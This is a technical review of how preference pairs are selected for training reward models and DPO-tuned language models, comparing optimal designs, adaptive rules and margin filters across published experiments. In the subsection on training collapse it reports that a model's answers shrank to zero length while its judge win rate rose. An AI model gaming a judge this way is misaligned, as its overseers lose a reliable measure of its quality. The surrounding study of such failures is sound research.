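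The proof also requires features and weights of length at most 1, which limits every gap to 2. The value of p(1 − p) then lies between 0.105 and 0.25. Scheid and colleagues leave this term out of their design, which therefore misjudges the information in a label by a factor of at most 2.4. Mukherjee and colleagues make the same assumption for ranked answers. They also tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit with two answers per prompt. Leaving out p(1 − p) would matter more with gaps of 3 or 4.

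Zhao and Jun's greedy rule was designed for ordering answers, but it also helps somewhat with choosing the best one. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, write eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Reward models trained on pairs selected by different methods then each picked one answer per prompt, and two independent reward models scored the picks. At all three labelling budgets, both gave higher scores to the greedy rule's picks than to those of each of the five alternatives. The advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

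### Training a policy

A policy is a language model treated as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Reinforcement learning and DPO adjust all of these probabilities, so errors in the estimated values matter even when those values rank the best answer first. How much an error matters depends on how often the policy would produce the answers involved.

Han and colleagues derive a design from this cost. They show that, measured by reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model, a policy falls short of the best possible one by exactly β times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Close to the best policy, this divergence is roughly a quadratic function of the errors in the model's parameters. The expected size of those errors depends on which pairs were labelled. Putting the two together gives a shortfall proportional to

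tr(I Σ⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of labels and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a model whose scores are weighted sums of features, I is the covariance of the features of answers that the best policy would write. Σ is the average of z zᵀ over the labelled pairs, where z again lists the differences in features between two answers.

The trace is half the average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z over pairs of answers drawn at random from the best policy for the same prompt. The quantity zᵀΣ⁻¹z measures how poorly the labelled pairs determine the gap between two answers. A good design therefore determines the gaps between answers that the trained model will often write, and uses few comparisons to distinguish answers that it will almost never write.

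Han and colleagues prove that the shortfall of a DPO-trained policy is at most a constant times this expression, and that no other method of learning from the same design can achieve a shortfall below a smaller constant times the expression's average over plausible parameters. The bounds match in that both depend on the design through the same trace, but their constants can differ greatly. For scores that are weighted sums of features, the upper bound's constant grows with the number of directions to be learned and with 1/κ², where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that the model allows. If score gaps can reach 3, 1/κ² is about 490.

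The best policy isn't known before training, so the developer calculates both matrices using the starting model instead. This provably does little harm if the best policy is close to the starting model. The developer can then choose all the pairs before buying any labels.

#### The missing factor

The matrix Σ contains no p(1 − p). Fisher information multiplies each z zᵀ by this factor, and Han and colleagues instead bound it above and below and move it into the constants. Their criterion therefore favours pairs that together cover the feature directions the policy depends on, and gives no credit for closeness in value. Two pairs with the same z count equally even if one is an even match and the other has a gap of 3, although the even match gives about 5.5 times as much information. (With fixed weights, the same z always means the same gap, but the same holds for pairs with equally large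 differences in other directions.)

Leaving the factor out spares the developer from estimating the gaps. This does little harm if all the gaps are small, but if they vary widely, the criterion will overrate pairs with lopsided results. The criterion still gives no reason to discard close pairs, and it would rate many of them highly where close pairs tend to differ a lot in content.

#### Tests of the trace criterion

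In Han and colleagues' first simulation, every answer had its own value and the starting model strongly favoured some answers over others. Choosing pairs with the starting model's parameters worked almost as well as choosing them with the true ones, and both methods clearly beat uniform sampling. Drawing answers in proportion to how often the starting model writes them did badly and hardly improved with more labels, even though developers do something close to this when they generate two answers and send them to a judge. The true values were deliberately close together, which keeps p(1 − p) near its maximum for every pair, so the simulation couldn't measure how much worse the results get when that factor is left out.

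A second simulation used 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. The policy's shortfall was 4–44% smaller than with Dope, depending on the number of labels, and 58–61% smaller than with a version of ActiveDPO that chooses all its pairs in one batch. ActiveDPO selects pairs using rewards estimated from the language model itself. It normally does so repeatedly as labels arrive, so the one-batch version may perform worse than the usual one. The comparison with Dope is more informative, because Dope also uses an optimal design without p(1 − p). The difference between the two methods comes mostly from giving weight to the answers that the policy will write. The averages cover only five generated problems, each repeated 20 times.

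The researchers then trained GPT-2-large, an older language model, to write positive film reviews using the IMDb dataset, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. Each training run used 175 labelled pairs. In one version, the model wrote two reviews for each of 1,000 prompts, and the design chose 175 of these 1,000 pairs. In the other, the model wrote eight reviews for each of 175 prompts, and the design chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. Both versions gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and divergence from the starting model than the comparison method did.

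But the baseline was the first 175 pairs, or the first two reviews for each prompt, which is much like choosing at random. The design beat this baseline over 30 repetitions for the choice of prompts and 80 for the choice of reviews, but that doesn't show that it beats D-optimality, Zhao and Jun's rule or a margin filter.

The test on Anthropic-HH has the same limitation. The design selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 existing pairs (50% or 60%), and the alternative took the same number from the start of the dataset. If the dataset groups similar conversations together, its first half would also be less varied than a random half, making the alternative weaker still. Han and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on each selection, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers to 500 test prompts with the dataset's preferred answers. The model trained on the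 designed selection beat the preferred answers more often than the other model did, at both selection sizes and at all three levels of randomness in the generated text. When half the data is kept, two selections are bound to overlap a good deal, so even a modest advantage is of some interest.

### One filter under three uses

The earlier example of four items shows how much the use of the values matters when choosing pairs. Each item beats the next with odds of 3 to 1, and a filter at a gap of 2 leaves only the pairs 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4. The table compares the filtered design with three others. The design weighted toward the top gives 65% of the labels to items 1 and 2, 22% to items 2 and 3, and 13% to items 3 and 4.

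For ordering the items and for finding the best one, the table gives the number of labels needed for every relevant gap to be two standard errors wide. For a policy, it gives the expected shortfall with 300 labels, assuming the starting model writes all four answers equally often and β is 1. Under these assumptions, the best policy writes the four answers 67.5%, 22.5%, 7.5% and 2.5% of the time.

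| Use | Three neighbouring pairs | Weighted toward the top | All six pairs equally | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order all four items | 53 labels | 136 labels | 73 labels | 510 labels |
| Find the best item | 53 labels | 27 labels | 73 labels | 399 labels |
| Train a policy | 0.0089 | 0.0083 | 0.0097 | 0.041 |

The normal approximation behind these figures is rough for such small numbers of labels, so the ratios are more reliable than the totals. Ordering the items takes almost ten times as many labels with the filter as with the three neighbouring pairs. For finding the best item, the filter needs about 15 times as many labels as the design weighted toward the top. That design is a poor choice for ordering because it uses few labels on the bottom two items.

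The filter does the least damage to the policy, but its shortfall is still nearly five times that of the best design in the table. Most of the shortfall comes from the gap between items 1 and 2, because the policy produces those two answers 90% of the time and the filter removes their direct comparison. With a smaller β, the best policy produces the top answer even more often, and training a policy becomes more like finding the best answer.

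Han and colleagues' criterion, which omits the factor p(1 − p), would greatly understate the filter's effect. Without that factor, the trace is 1.00 for the three neighbouring pairs and 1.29 for the filtered design, an increase of 29%, when the filter actually multiplies the shortfall by 4.6. The criterion also ranks the equal split over all six pairs first, at 0.73, although the full calculation ranks it behind both unfiltered alternatives. A developer who expects wide gaps should therefore include p(1 − p), using rough estimates from an existing reward model or a small first batch of labels.

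A filter requires far fewer extra labels when the best answer is well ahead of the others. Suppose item 1 is 3 log-odds better than three equally good items, and the developer only wants to find the best. A filter at 2 log-odds keeps every comparison with item 1 and drops the comparisons among the other three. It needs about 70% more labels than a design that includes some of those comparisons, which help by pooling what the labels reveal about the three weaker items. If labels are cheap, a developer might accept the increase for a simpler rule, but would need to know beforehand that no other answer is close to the best.

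## Adaptive selection compared with random sampling

A developer who buys labels in batches can use the results of one batch to choose the next. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule does this, as do most active learning methods. The usual baseline is to choose pairs at random, which takes almost no computing time and covers the whole pool. An adaptive rule is worth using only if it saves enough labels to justify refitting the model after each batch and scoring every candidate pair.

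### Three rules for the next pair

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose predicted result is closest to even. Ensemble disagreement trains several models on the same labels with different random choices, then picks the pair on which their predictions differ most. Expected information gain picks the pair whose label should most reduce uncertainty about the items' values.

A result can be hard to predict because the items really are evenly matched, or because the learner doesn't yet know the gap. A label teaches the learner much only in the second case. Information theory measures unpredictability by entropy, which for a label is 1 bit if both results are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The expected information gain is

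(entropy of the label) − (average entropy of the label for someone who knew the gap).

The table applies the three rules to four pairs. For ensemble disagreement, it assumes that the models divide equally between the possible gaps.

| What the learner knows about the gap | Predicted win rate | Entropy of the label (bits) | Standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions | Expected information gain (bits) |
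|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 points | 0 |
| It is 3 or −3, with equal probability | 50% | 1.00 | 45 points | 0.72 |
| It is 3 or −1, with equal probability | 61% | 0.96 | 34 points | 0.41 |
| It is 3 | 95% | 0.28 | 0 points | 0 |

A label on the first pair is random and gives the learner no information, because the learner already knows that the items are equal. A label on the second pair is just as unpredictable, but it leaves the learner nearly certain which item is better. Uncertainty sampling gives these two pairs the same priority, and it ranks the uninformative first pair above the informative third pair.

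Ensemble disagreement puts the four pairs in the same order as information gain, but the two rules can rank other pairs differently. Suppose half the models predict a win rate of 90% on one pair and half predict 99%, while on another pair they predict 50% and 59%. The models disagree by nine points on both pairs, but a label on the first gives over five times as much information. The worse item in that pair has either a 10% or a 1% chance of winning, so a win for it would be strong evidence for the models that predicted 90%.

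When the learner's uncertainty about a gap is small, with variance s², the expected information gain from a label is roughly λs²/2 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Here λ is the information in a label about the gap, which is largest for an even match. The variance s² is zero for a gap the learner already knows and small for near-duplicate answers. Uncertainty sampling ignores s², so it is a reasonable shortcut only when the learner is about equally unsure of every gap. Since s² equals V/N, information gain depends on λV, the same product used to decide whether a D-optimal design should give a pair more labels.

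Calculating the gain directly requires refitting the model for both possible results of every candidate pair. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, pointed out that the difference between the two entropies gives the same value with a single fit. They applied this method to a flexible model of preferences with no fixed list of weights, and derived a simple approximation for both entropies. They also warned that choosing the case with the most unpredictable label does not separate noise in the labels from uncertainty about the model, and cited demonstrations in which this rule repeatedly selected the noisiest cases.

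Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement in 2017 to choose which clips of behaviour to show people. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, call this a crude approximation to information gain and note that Christiano and colleagues found it made results worse on some tasks.

### Bayesian methods against random pairs

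#### A small language model

Cercola and colleagues use less computation than an ensemble would by estimating uncertainty only in the reward model's final layer, which has about 512 weights. They treat the possible values of these weights as normally distributed around the fitted ones. The distribution is narrower when the likelihood has a sharper peak.

For each prompt, the language model writes several answers. The method draws a plausible score for each answer from this distribution and takes the highest-scoring one as the first of the pair. It then chooses an opponent, favouring either strong answers or the answer whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain. The baseline compares two random answers. Another model, PairRM, judges the pairs in place of a human. The table shows how often the reward model predicted the preferred answer on new prompts.

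| How the method chose the opponent | 1,400 training pairs (average of three runs) | 3,500 training pairs (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain result | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mixture of the two approaches | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Strong answers | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| Baseline: two random answers | 56.1% | 54.9% |

Every adaptive version beat the baseline, but the larger experiment is hard to interpret. The baseline's accuracy fell when it had more labels, which suggests that results from a single run are noisy. The model also had only 70 million parameters, and even its best accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

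Choosing the most uncertain opponent was no better than choosing a strong one, and it was worse with more labels. Much of the gain may therefore come from comparing good answers with each other rather than from measuring uncertainty. Two strong answers are often close in value, so this result gives little support to margin filters, although the researchers didn't test one.

#### Ranking simulated items

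*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, October 2026) compared six selection rules on simulated rankings of 5 to 25 items, with an average of 5 to 30 comparisons per item. Each item had its own value, as in the earlier four-item example, drawn from a distribution with a spread of 15. In each comparison, the researchers added random noise to both items' values, and the item with the higher total won. They ran every combination of settings 50 times.

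The "entropy" rule picks the pair with the least predictable result, which makes it a form of uncertainty sampling. It recovered the ranking best when the noise had a standard deviation of 5 or less. At a standard deviation of 10, the highest level, a rule designed to separate the items' estimated values did better, but the entropy rule still estimated the uncertainty in each item's rank more accurately.

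This success is consistent with the example of the known even pair. At a noise level of 5, the better item wins at least 98% of the time in about half of all possible pairs. Random selection therefore uses many labels on pairs whose outcome is nearly certain, which uncertainty sampling avoids. The learner also rarely has enough data to establish that a pair is even. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ten comparisons with evenly matched opponents leave a standard error of about 0.63 on an item's value, so the gap between two such items is still quite uncertain. At the highest noise level, more pairs are hard to predict however many labels they receive, so the weakness of uncertainty sampling starts to matter.

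The simulation also had no near-duplicates, because every pair involved two separate unknown values. The researchers measured success by the ordering of all the items, which is the use of the values where close pairs matter most.

Adaptive rules can leave many pairs uncompared. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, the entropy rule selected only 49% of the possible pairs. Choosing a fifth of the comparisons at random raised this to 72%. The final rankings were about as accurate without the random comparisons, or slightly more accurate. But the researchers' proof that the estimates converge to the true values requires every pair to keep receiving some share of the comparisons, which random selection guarantees.

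They also simulated careless judging by replacing some results with coin tosses. With ten items, 100 comparisons and a noise level of 5, the entropy rule typically put 2 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. Replacing 30% of the results did not change this number. Coin tosses favour no item systematically, so the test does not show how the rule performs when judges share a bias.

### A rule with two opposite descriptions

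Active learning for DPO often starts from a rule in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). The rule gives priority to pairs with larger differences in implicit reward. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it this way, but *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as choosing the pairs with the smallest difference.

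The rule is therefore the opposite of uncertainty sampling. It works like a margin filter applied before labelling, using the margin from the model being trained. Muldrew and colleagues reason that confident predictions are valuable to check because DPO makes a large correction when they are wrong.

This argument leaves out how often the prediction is right. DPO multiplies each update by the probability the model had given to the losing answer winning. If the model predicts a result with 90% confidence, the multiplier is 0.9 when the model is wrong and 0.1 when it is right. If the model is right 90% of the time, the average is 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a pair predicted to be even. A wide predicted margin raises the average above 0.5 only if the model is wrong more often than it is right. The rule may still help, because a large difference in implicit reward probably means that the answers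 differ in ways that training has already affected, so a label can have more effect.

Muldrew and colleagues did find an improvement over random selection. They trained one model to write positive film reviews and another to summarise Reddit posts, each with about 800 million parameters. At each step, a model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 or 2,048 prompts, the rule picked 128 pairs, and GPT-4 labelled them. The researchers then retrained the model from its starting point on all the labels so far.

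With 256 labels, the reviews beat those of the starting model 82% of the time under adaptive selection and 76% under random selection. With 768 labels, the figures were 90% and 88%. After 512 labels, the summaries beat human-written ones 60% of the time under adaptive selection and 56% under random selection. Each figure is an average over nine runs. The first 128 labels made no clear difference, as expected, because implicit rewards are all zero before training. The researchers also found many confident but wrong predictions among the pairs the rule had selected.

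#### The reversed version

Xu and colleagues used the rule as a baseline for their own method. If their experiments followed their description, they tested choosing the pairs that the model predicts to be close. They collected 300 labels in each of four rounds and measured accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics (WebInstruct). Their judge was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers.

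| Model and test | Random pairs | Pairs predicted to be closest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 34.6% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, WebInstruct | 9.6% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, WebInstruct | 44.1% | 51.3% |

The predicted-close pairs gave better results in four of the six cases and slightly worse ones in the other two. The two largest gains were in physics, where the test had only 156 problems, so those gains amount to about 8 and 11 more correct answers.

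A model can predict a near tie between two responses that differ clearly in quality. In mathematics, for example, it may be unable to choose between a correct solution and a wrong one, while a judge with the answer key can tell immediately. Labeling such pairs corrects a serious mistake, and a filter based on the judge's ratings would keep these pairs.

### A larger test against random pairs

Oh and colleagues tested the original rule, which selects pairs with larger differences first, on newer models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. At each step, the current model wrote new answers, a judge labelled the selected pairs, and DPO updated the model.

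The adaptive version first chose the prompts with the highest entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's answers are. It then chose the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The entropy estimate adds up the improbability of every word in an answer, so the first step probably favours prompts with long answers. The random version picked from the same kind of pool and used the same number of labels.

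The judges ranged from a weak reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, to the strong reward model Skywork and the GPT-5 family. A fourth judge, Beaver, specialised in safety. The researchers measured the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. They ran each combination of model, task and judge with three random seeds. The table shows how often each method had the higher average win rate.

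| Judge | Combinations tested | Random selection higher | Adaptive selection higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 27 | 17 | 10 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the researchers conclude that adaptive selection has no consistent advantage. With the GPT-5 judges, though, random selection was ahead every time, by 3 to 19 percentage points.

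One cycle of selecting, labelling and training took 181 seconds with the adaptive rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. Three more minutes on one processor could be worthwhile if the adaptive rule saved a batch of expert labels, but here it didn't save any.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection does well because modern models need little steering and the answers they write during training are already informative. That may be part of the reason, but a rule that favours wide predicted margins may also be a poor way to find informative pairs, since a good model will already predict many of their labels correctly. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't include uncertainty sampling, information gain or an optimal design. In particular, it didn't test choosing close pairs. The closest parallel to that is a filter based on predicted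 margins, which would also have done no better than random selection.

#### When training collapsed

Some training runs damaged the model even as its win rate with the judge rose. When Gemma-2B was trained on Beaver's labels, the average length of its answers fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate rose above 70%. To detect such failures, the researchers also measured each model's average accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability.

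They report that adaptive selection helped most with Gemma-2B on harmlessness. Random selection lowered its average accuracy by 9.6 percentage points with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while adaptive selection left it almost unchanged. Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa also lost 11.5 points under random selection but only 0.9 under adaptive selection.

Results on instruction following were less favourable. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under adaptive selection and gained a point under random selection. With Skywork, it lost 10.4 points under random selection and less than one under adaptive selection. Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods.

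Over all 27 combinations, average drops this large occurred six times with random selection and three times with adaptive selection. The spread between runs suggests that most of these drops came from one failed run out of three. The adaptive rule may make collapse less likely, but it doesn't prevent collapse, and a handful of failures in 81 runs per method is weak evidence of a difference.

### Why adaptive pairing can inflate reliability

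Teachers sometimes grade essays by comparing them in pairs, and examiners then want to know how far to trust the ranking. A common measure is scale separation reliability:

(variance of the estimated values − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated values.

The measure is meant to show what share of the spread in the estimates reflects real differences. Jayasinghe and colleagues describe two reviews, covering 26 and 101 sets of comparisons, which found that it was a good guide to how well judges agree. But they also cite Bramley's 2015 warning, in *Investigating the reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, that choosing informative pairs adaptively can make the measure too high.

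The problem arises because adaptive pairing can prevent later comparisons from correcting early luck. Suppose many essays are all equally good, so the true reliability is zero. Teachers first compare each essay with 20 others chosen at random. The estimated values then have a variance of about 0.2, all due to chance. The teachers then compare each essay 20 more times, but only with essays that won equally often in the first round. These comparisons rank the essays within each group, but they provide no evidence about whether one group is better than another. The essays that won more often by chance in the first round therefore keep their lead as a group.

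| Pairing in the second round | Variance of the estimated values | Average squared standard error | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random opponents | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Opponents with the same number of wins | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The standard errors are the same in both rows because the usual formula counts all 40 comparisons and ignores how the pairs were chosen. The inflation is much smaller when the essays really differ, because an essay that was lucky in the first round then meets mostly better opponents, and its losses to them correct part of the error. The measure is therefore most misleading when the essays differ little, which is also when examiners most need a warning.

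Adaptive selection doesn't necessarily bias the estimates in the long run, since they still converge if every pair continues to receive labels. But a developer with a limited number of labels may overestimate how precise the estimates are. Zhao and Jun's main algorithm avoids this problem by fitting its final model to fresh labels.

A Bayesian model can also reduce the inflation if it estimates from the data how much the items vary. In the example, the spread after the first round was no larger than chance would produce, so the model would pull the estimates back together. Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a version of the reliability measure based on such a model, and argue that it doesn't depend on how the pairs were selected. In their simulations, it rose as the rankings became more accurate, but they didn't simulate items with no real differences, the case where inflation is worst. One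 of their selection rules chooses pairs to increase an estimate of reliability, which makes that estimate a poor check on how well the rule works.

A safer check is to see how well the fitted values predict the labels on a separate random sample of pairs, drawn independently of the adaptive rule.

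## Language-model experiments on margin filters

Language models trained with DPO on wide pairs usually do better on chatbot benchmarks than models trained on the same number of close pairs, even though close pairs often carry more information under the Bradley–Terry model. Either the labels on close pairs are unreliable, or performance after short DPO training runs depends on something other than information. The experiments offer some evidence for both explanations.

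Most of these experiments use AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts. A judge model compares the trained model's answer to each prompt with a reference answer, usually from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. Because judges tend to favour long answers, researchers also report a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate the result for answers of equal length.

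### Wide pairs against close pairs

Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating difference, drew 5,000 random pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with DPO. Training on the pairs with the largest differences gave the highest win rates, both raw and length-controlled, and training on those with the smallest gave the lowest. Training loss was also lower on the large-difference pairs, but that would happen with any labels that are easy to predict.

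The researchers also trained on 2,000 pairs with exactly tied ratings, where the choice of preferred answer is arbitrary. Llama 3 8B's raw win rate fell from 10% to between 6% and 8%, while Mistral 7B ended slightly above its starting point. Whether the tied ratings were high or low made little difference.

### Comparison or imitation

Pang and colleagues found a use for these close pairs. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the largest rating difference to the smallest and trains with DPO on those with a difference of at least 0.5. It then uses the remaining 7,387 pairs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer word by word. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2.

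| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuning on all preferred answers | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning on pairs below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning on pairs below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning on pairs below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The gain from the last stage must come from imitation, because supervised fine-tuning never uses the rejected answer. A comparison could still help by showing which answer is better to imitate, but the ratings in these 7,387 pairs are tied. The result therefore doesn't show that a learner can learn preferences from close pairs.

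Imitation alone isn't enough either, since fine-tuning on every preferred answer made the model much worse. Pang and colleagues suggest that the final fine-tuning stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long answers. This fits their test of DPO alone with the close pairs discarded. Compared with that model, adding the fine-tuning stage clearly raised the length-controlled win rate but not the raw one, so most of the gain in the raw win rate came from the DPO stage.

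Fine-tuning on the rejected answers from the same pairs would show whether the labels matter at all. The nearest test swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth, so DPO was applied to the ties and fine-tuning to slightly wider pairs. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. Because the swap changed both stages, the fall may come from training on ties with DPO rather than from imitating different answers. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B won 16.6% of comparisons with MixDPO and 20.4% with ordinary DPO.

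### Raising the threshold

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* tested several rating thresholds by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o added one of its own and scored them all from 0 to 6. The researchers then trained the model with DPO's loss on the pairs that met the threshold. The win rates are against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge.

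| Minimum difference | Pairs | Average score of rejected answers | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.7 | 36.6% | 41.2% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.4 | 37.7% | 42.9% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.0 | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.4 | 37.4% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.9 | 38.1% | 41.9% |

Every threshold improved on the starting model's length-controlled win rate of 31.7%. The differences between thresholds are too small to interpret, because each setting had one run and the standard error of a raw win rate is nearly two points.

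The study has no unfiltered run, but the first row is fairly close to one, because the scores were whole numbers and a minimum difference of 1 excludes only ties. However, the preferred answers in that row averaged 5.8 out of 6, so the data contain few comparisons between two mediocre answers. Rosset and colleagues, who introduced the method, compared a filter with training on all pairs and found that filtering helped.

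The flat results have two possible explanations. Wide pairs may be so much more useful that 1,815 of them can replace 148,764 mixed ones. Alternatively, the benchmark score may depend on a change that almost any of these pairs can produce quickly. The 1,815 pairs make only about 57 updates at the study's batch size of 32, not counting pairs reused from earlier rounds. Training on 1,815 pairs drawn at random from the first row would help distinguish these explanations.

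### Close pairs and contradicted labels

*Less is More* separates pairs with margins near zero from those with negative margins, where the scores contradict the label. The researchers used DPO to train Llama 3.2 3B on sets of 2,000 pairs whose margins were the most positive, the nearest zero or the most negative. They measured margins with an external reward model and with implicit rewards from a small model trained on 2,000 random pairs. GPT-4 judged the results.

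| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Reward model: most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward model: nearest zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model: most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit reward: most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit reward: nearest zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
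| Implicit reward: most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both measures combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs in the dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs with margins near zero gave worse results than training on random pairs in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points. This is the clearest evidence against training on close pairs. But pairs with strongly negative margins gave much worse results, 15 to 57 points below random. A minimum threshold removes both kinds, so much of its benefit may come from removing labels that the margins contradict. A developer could drop only the strongly negative pairs and keep the close ones, but none of these runs tested that.

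These results also provide little guidance on which pairs to label. The sign of the margin depends on the label, so a developer can't distinguish the most helpful pairs in the table from the most harmful ones before labelling them. All the filters had access to ratings or labels for the whole dataset, and the experiments counted only the resources used for training.

Choosing close pairs doesn't always hurt, even in this paper. In a larger test with 6,000 pairs, one rule chose pairs whose two answers were about equally related to the prompt, according to a language model's probabilities. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on these pairs reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.7% for random pairs, 26.3% for the pairs with the widest reward-model margins, and 28.6% for the full dataset. But with the base version of the model, the same rule gave 13.9%, below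 the 16.6% from the widest pairs.

The researchers attribute the advantage of wide pairs to the size of the learned values. Random label errors shrink the values toward zero, and selecting pairs with wide measured margins inflates them. The two effects can offset each other, but a developer can also correct the overall scale by lowering β. The comparisons on each dataset used a single value of β, so they don't separate the effect of better data from the effect of a better scale.

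#### Filtering by difficulty

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also found that less data can be better. They split the training set in half at random, trained a model with DPO on each half, and measured each model's loss on the pairs in the other half. After repeating this three times, they averaged the losses for each pair and kept the 50% of pairs with the lowest average loss. On UltraFeedback, this raised Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% and Llama 3 8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%.

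The discarded pairs, described as difficult, are those with the highest loss, which are not the same as close pairs. The loss is −log σ(m), where the margin m is the implicit reward difference in favour of the preferred answer. A pair with a margin of zero has a loss of 0.69, and every pair with a higher loss has a negative margin. The filter therefore first removes the pairs whose labels the implicit rewards contradict most strongly, and removes close pairs only after those.

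The researchers reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs to check whether those pairs were mislabelled. Performance still dropped when training reached them, so the researchers concluded that wrong labels weren't the main cause. But reversing the labels helps only if most of them are wrong. If the hardest 40% contains both wrong labels and close calls, reversing them all could spoil about as many labels as it corrects.

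The researchers think instead that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity. In a test with a smaller dataset, training worked best with 64% of the pairs for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. A filter tuned on a small model might therefore discard pairs that a larger model could use. The estimates come from curves fitted to ten runs per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

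Gao and colleagues' method lost part of its advantage over ordinary DPO when Pang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 as the judge. With Llama 3 8B, its raw win rate was 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for DPO, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower than DPO's, at 8.9% compared with 9.4%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers.

### When small margins seem to help

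One method instead trains on the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* reports that the tenth of pairs with the lowest gaps gave better results than the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. The tests covered four datasets and both reward models and DPO. The method ranks pairs by signed gap, so it takes the pairs with the most negative gaps first. Pairs chosen by almost the same rule gave some of the worst results in *Less is More*.

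The choice of scoring model may explain the conflict. In *Less is More*, the scoring model had already been trained on the kind of data it scored, so a strongly negative margin suggests that a label goes against the rest of the dataset. The other method uses a separate model already trained on preferences. If those preferences differ from the dataset's, a negative margin may point to something that the model hasn't learned but that can be learned from the dataset.

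The researchers' explanation is that small gaps produce large gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the model. But they measure the gaps with the scoring model and then train a different one. At the start of training, the second model gives every pair the same weight, whatever the scoring model's gap. The explanation also assumes that the gaps aren't negative, although the rule selects pairs with negative gaps.

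#### Clear to the judge, unclear to the model

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, offer a way to reconcile the two approaches. They rank each pair by

|difference in reward-model scores| − |difference in implicit rewards|.

A high score means that the reward model's margin is wide and the language model's is still narrow. Pairs get a low priority if both margins are wide, because the language model has already learned them, or if both are narrow, because there is little to learn.

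The absolute values protect against errors in the reward model. In one example, the reward model's margin favored the wrong answer by 6.2, and the language model's favored the right one by 5.5. Without absolute values, this pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and become a top choice for training. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. However, the rule also gives low priority to pairs where the language model is confidently wrong and the label would correct it.

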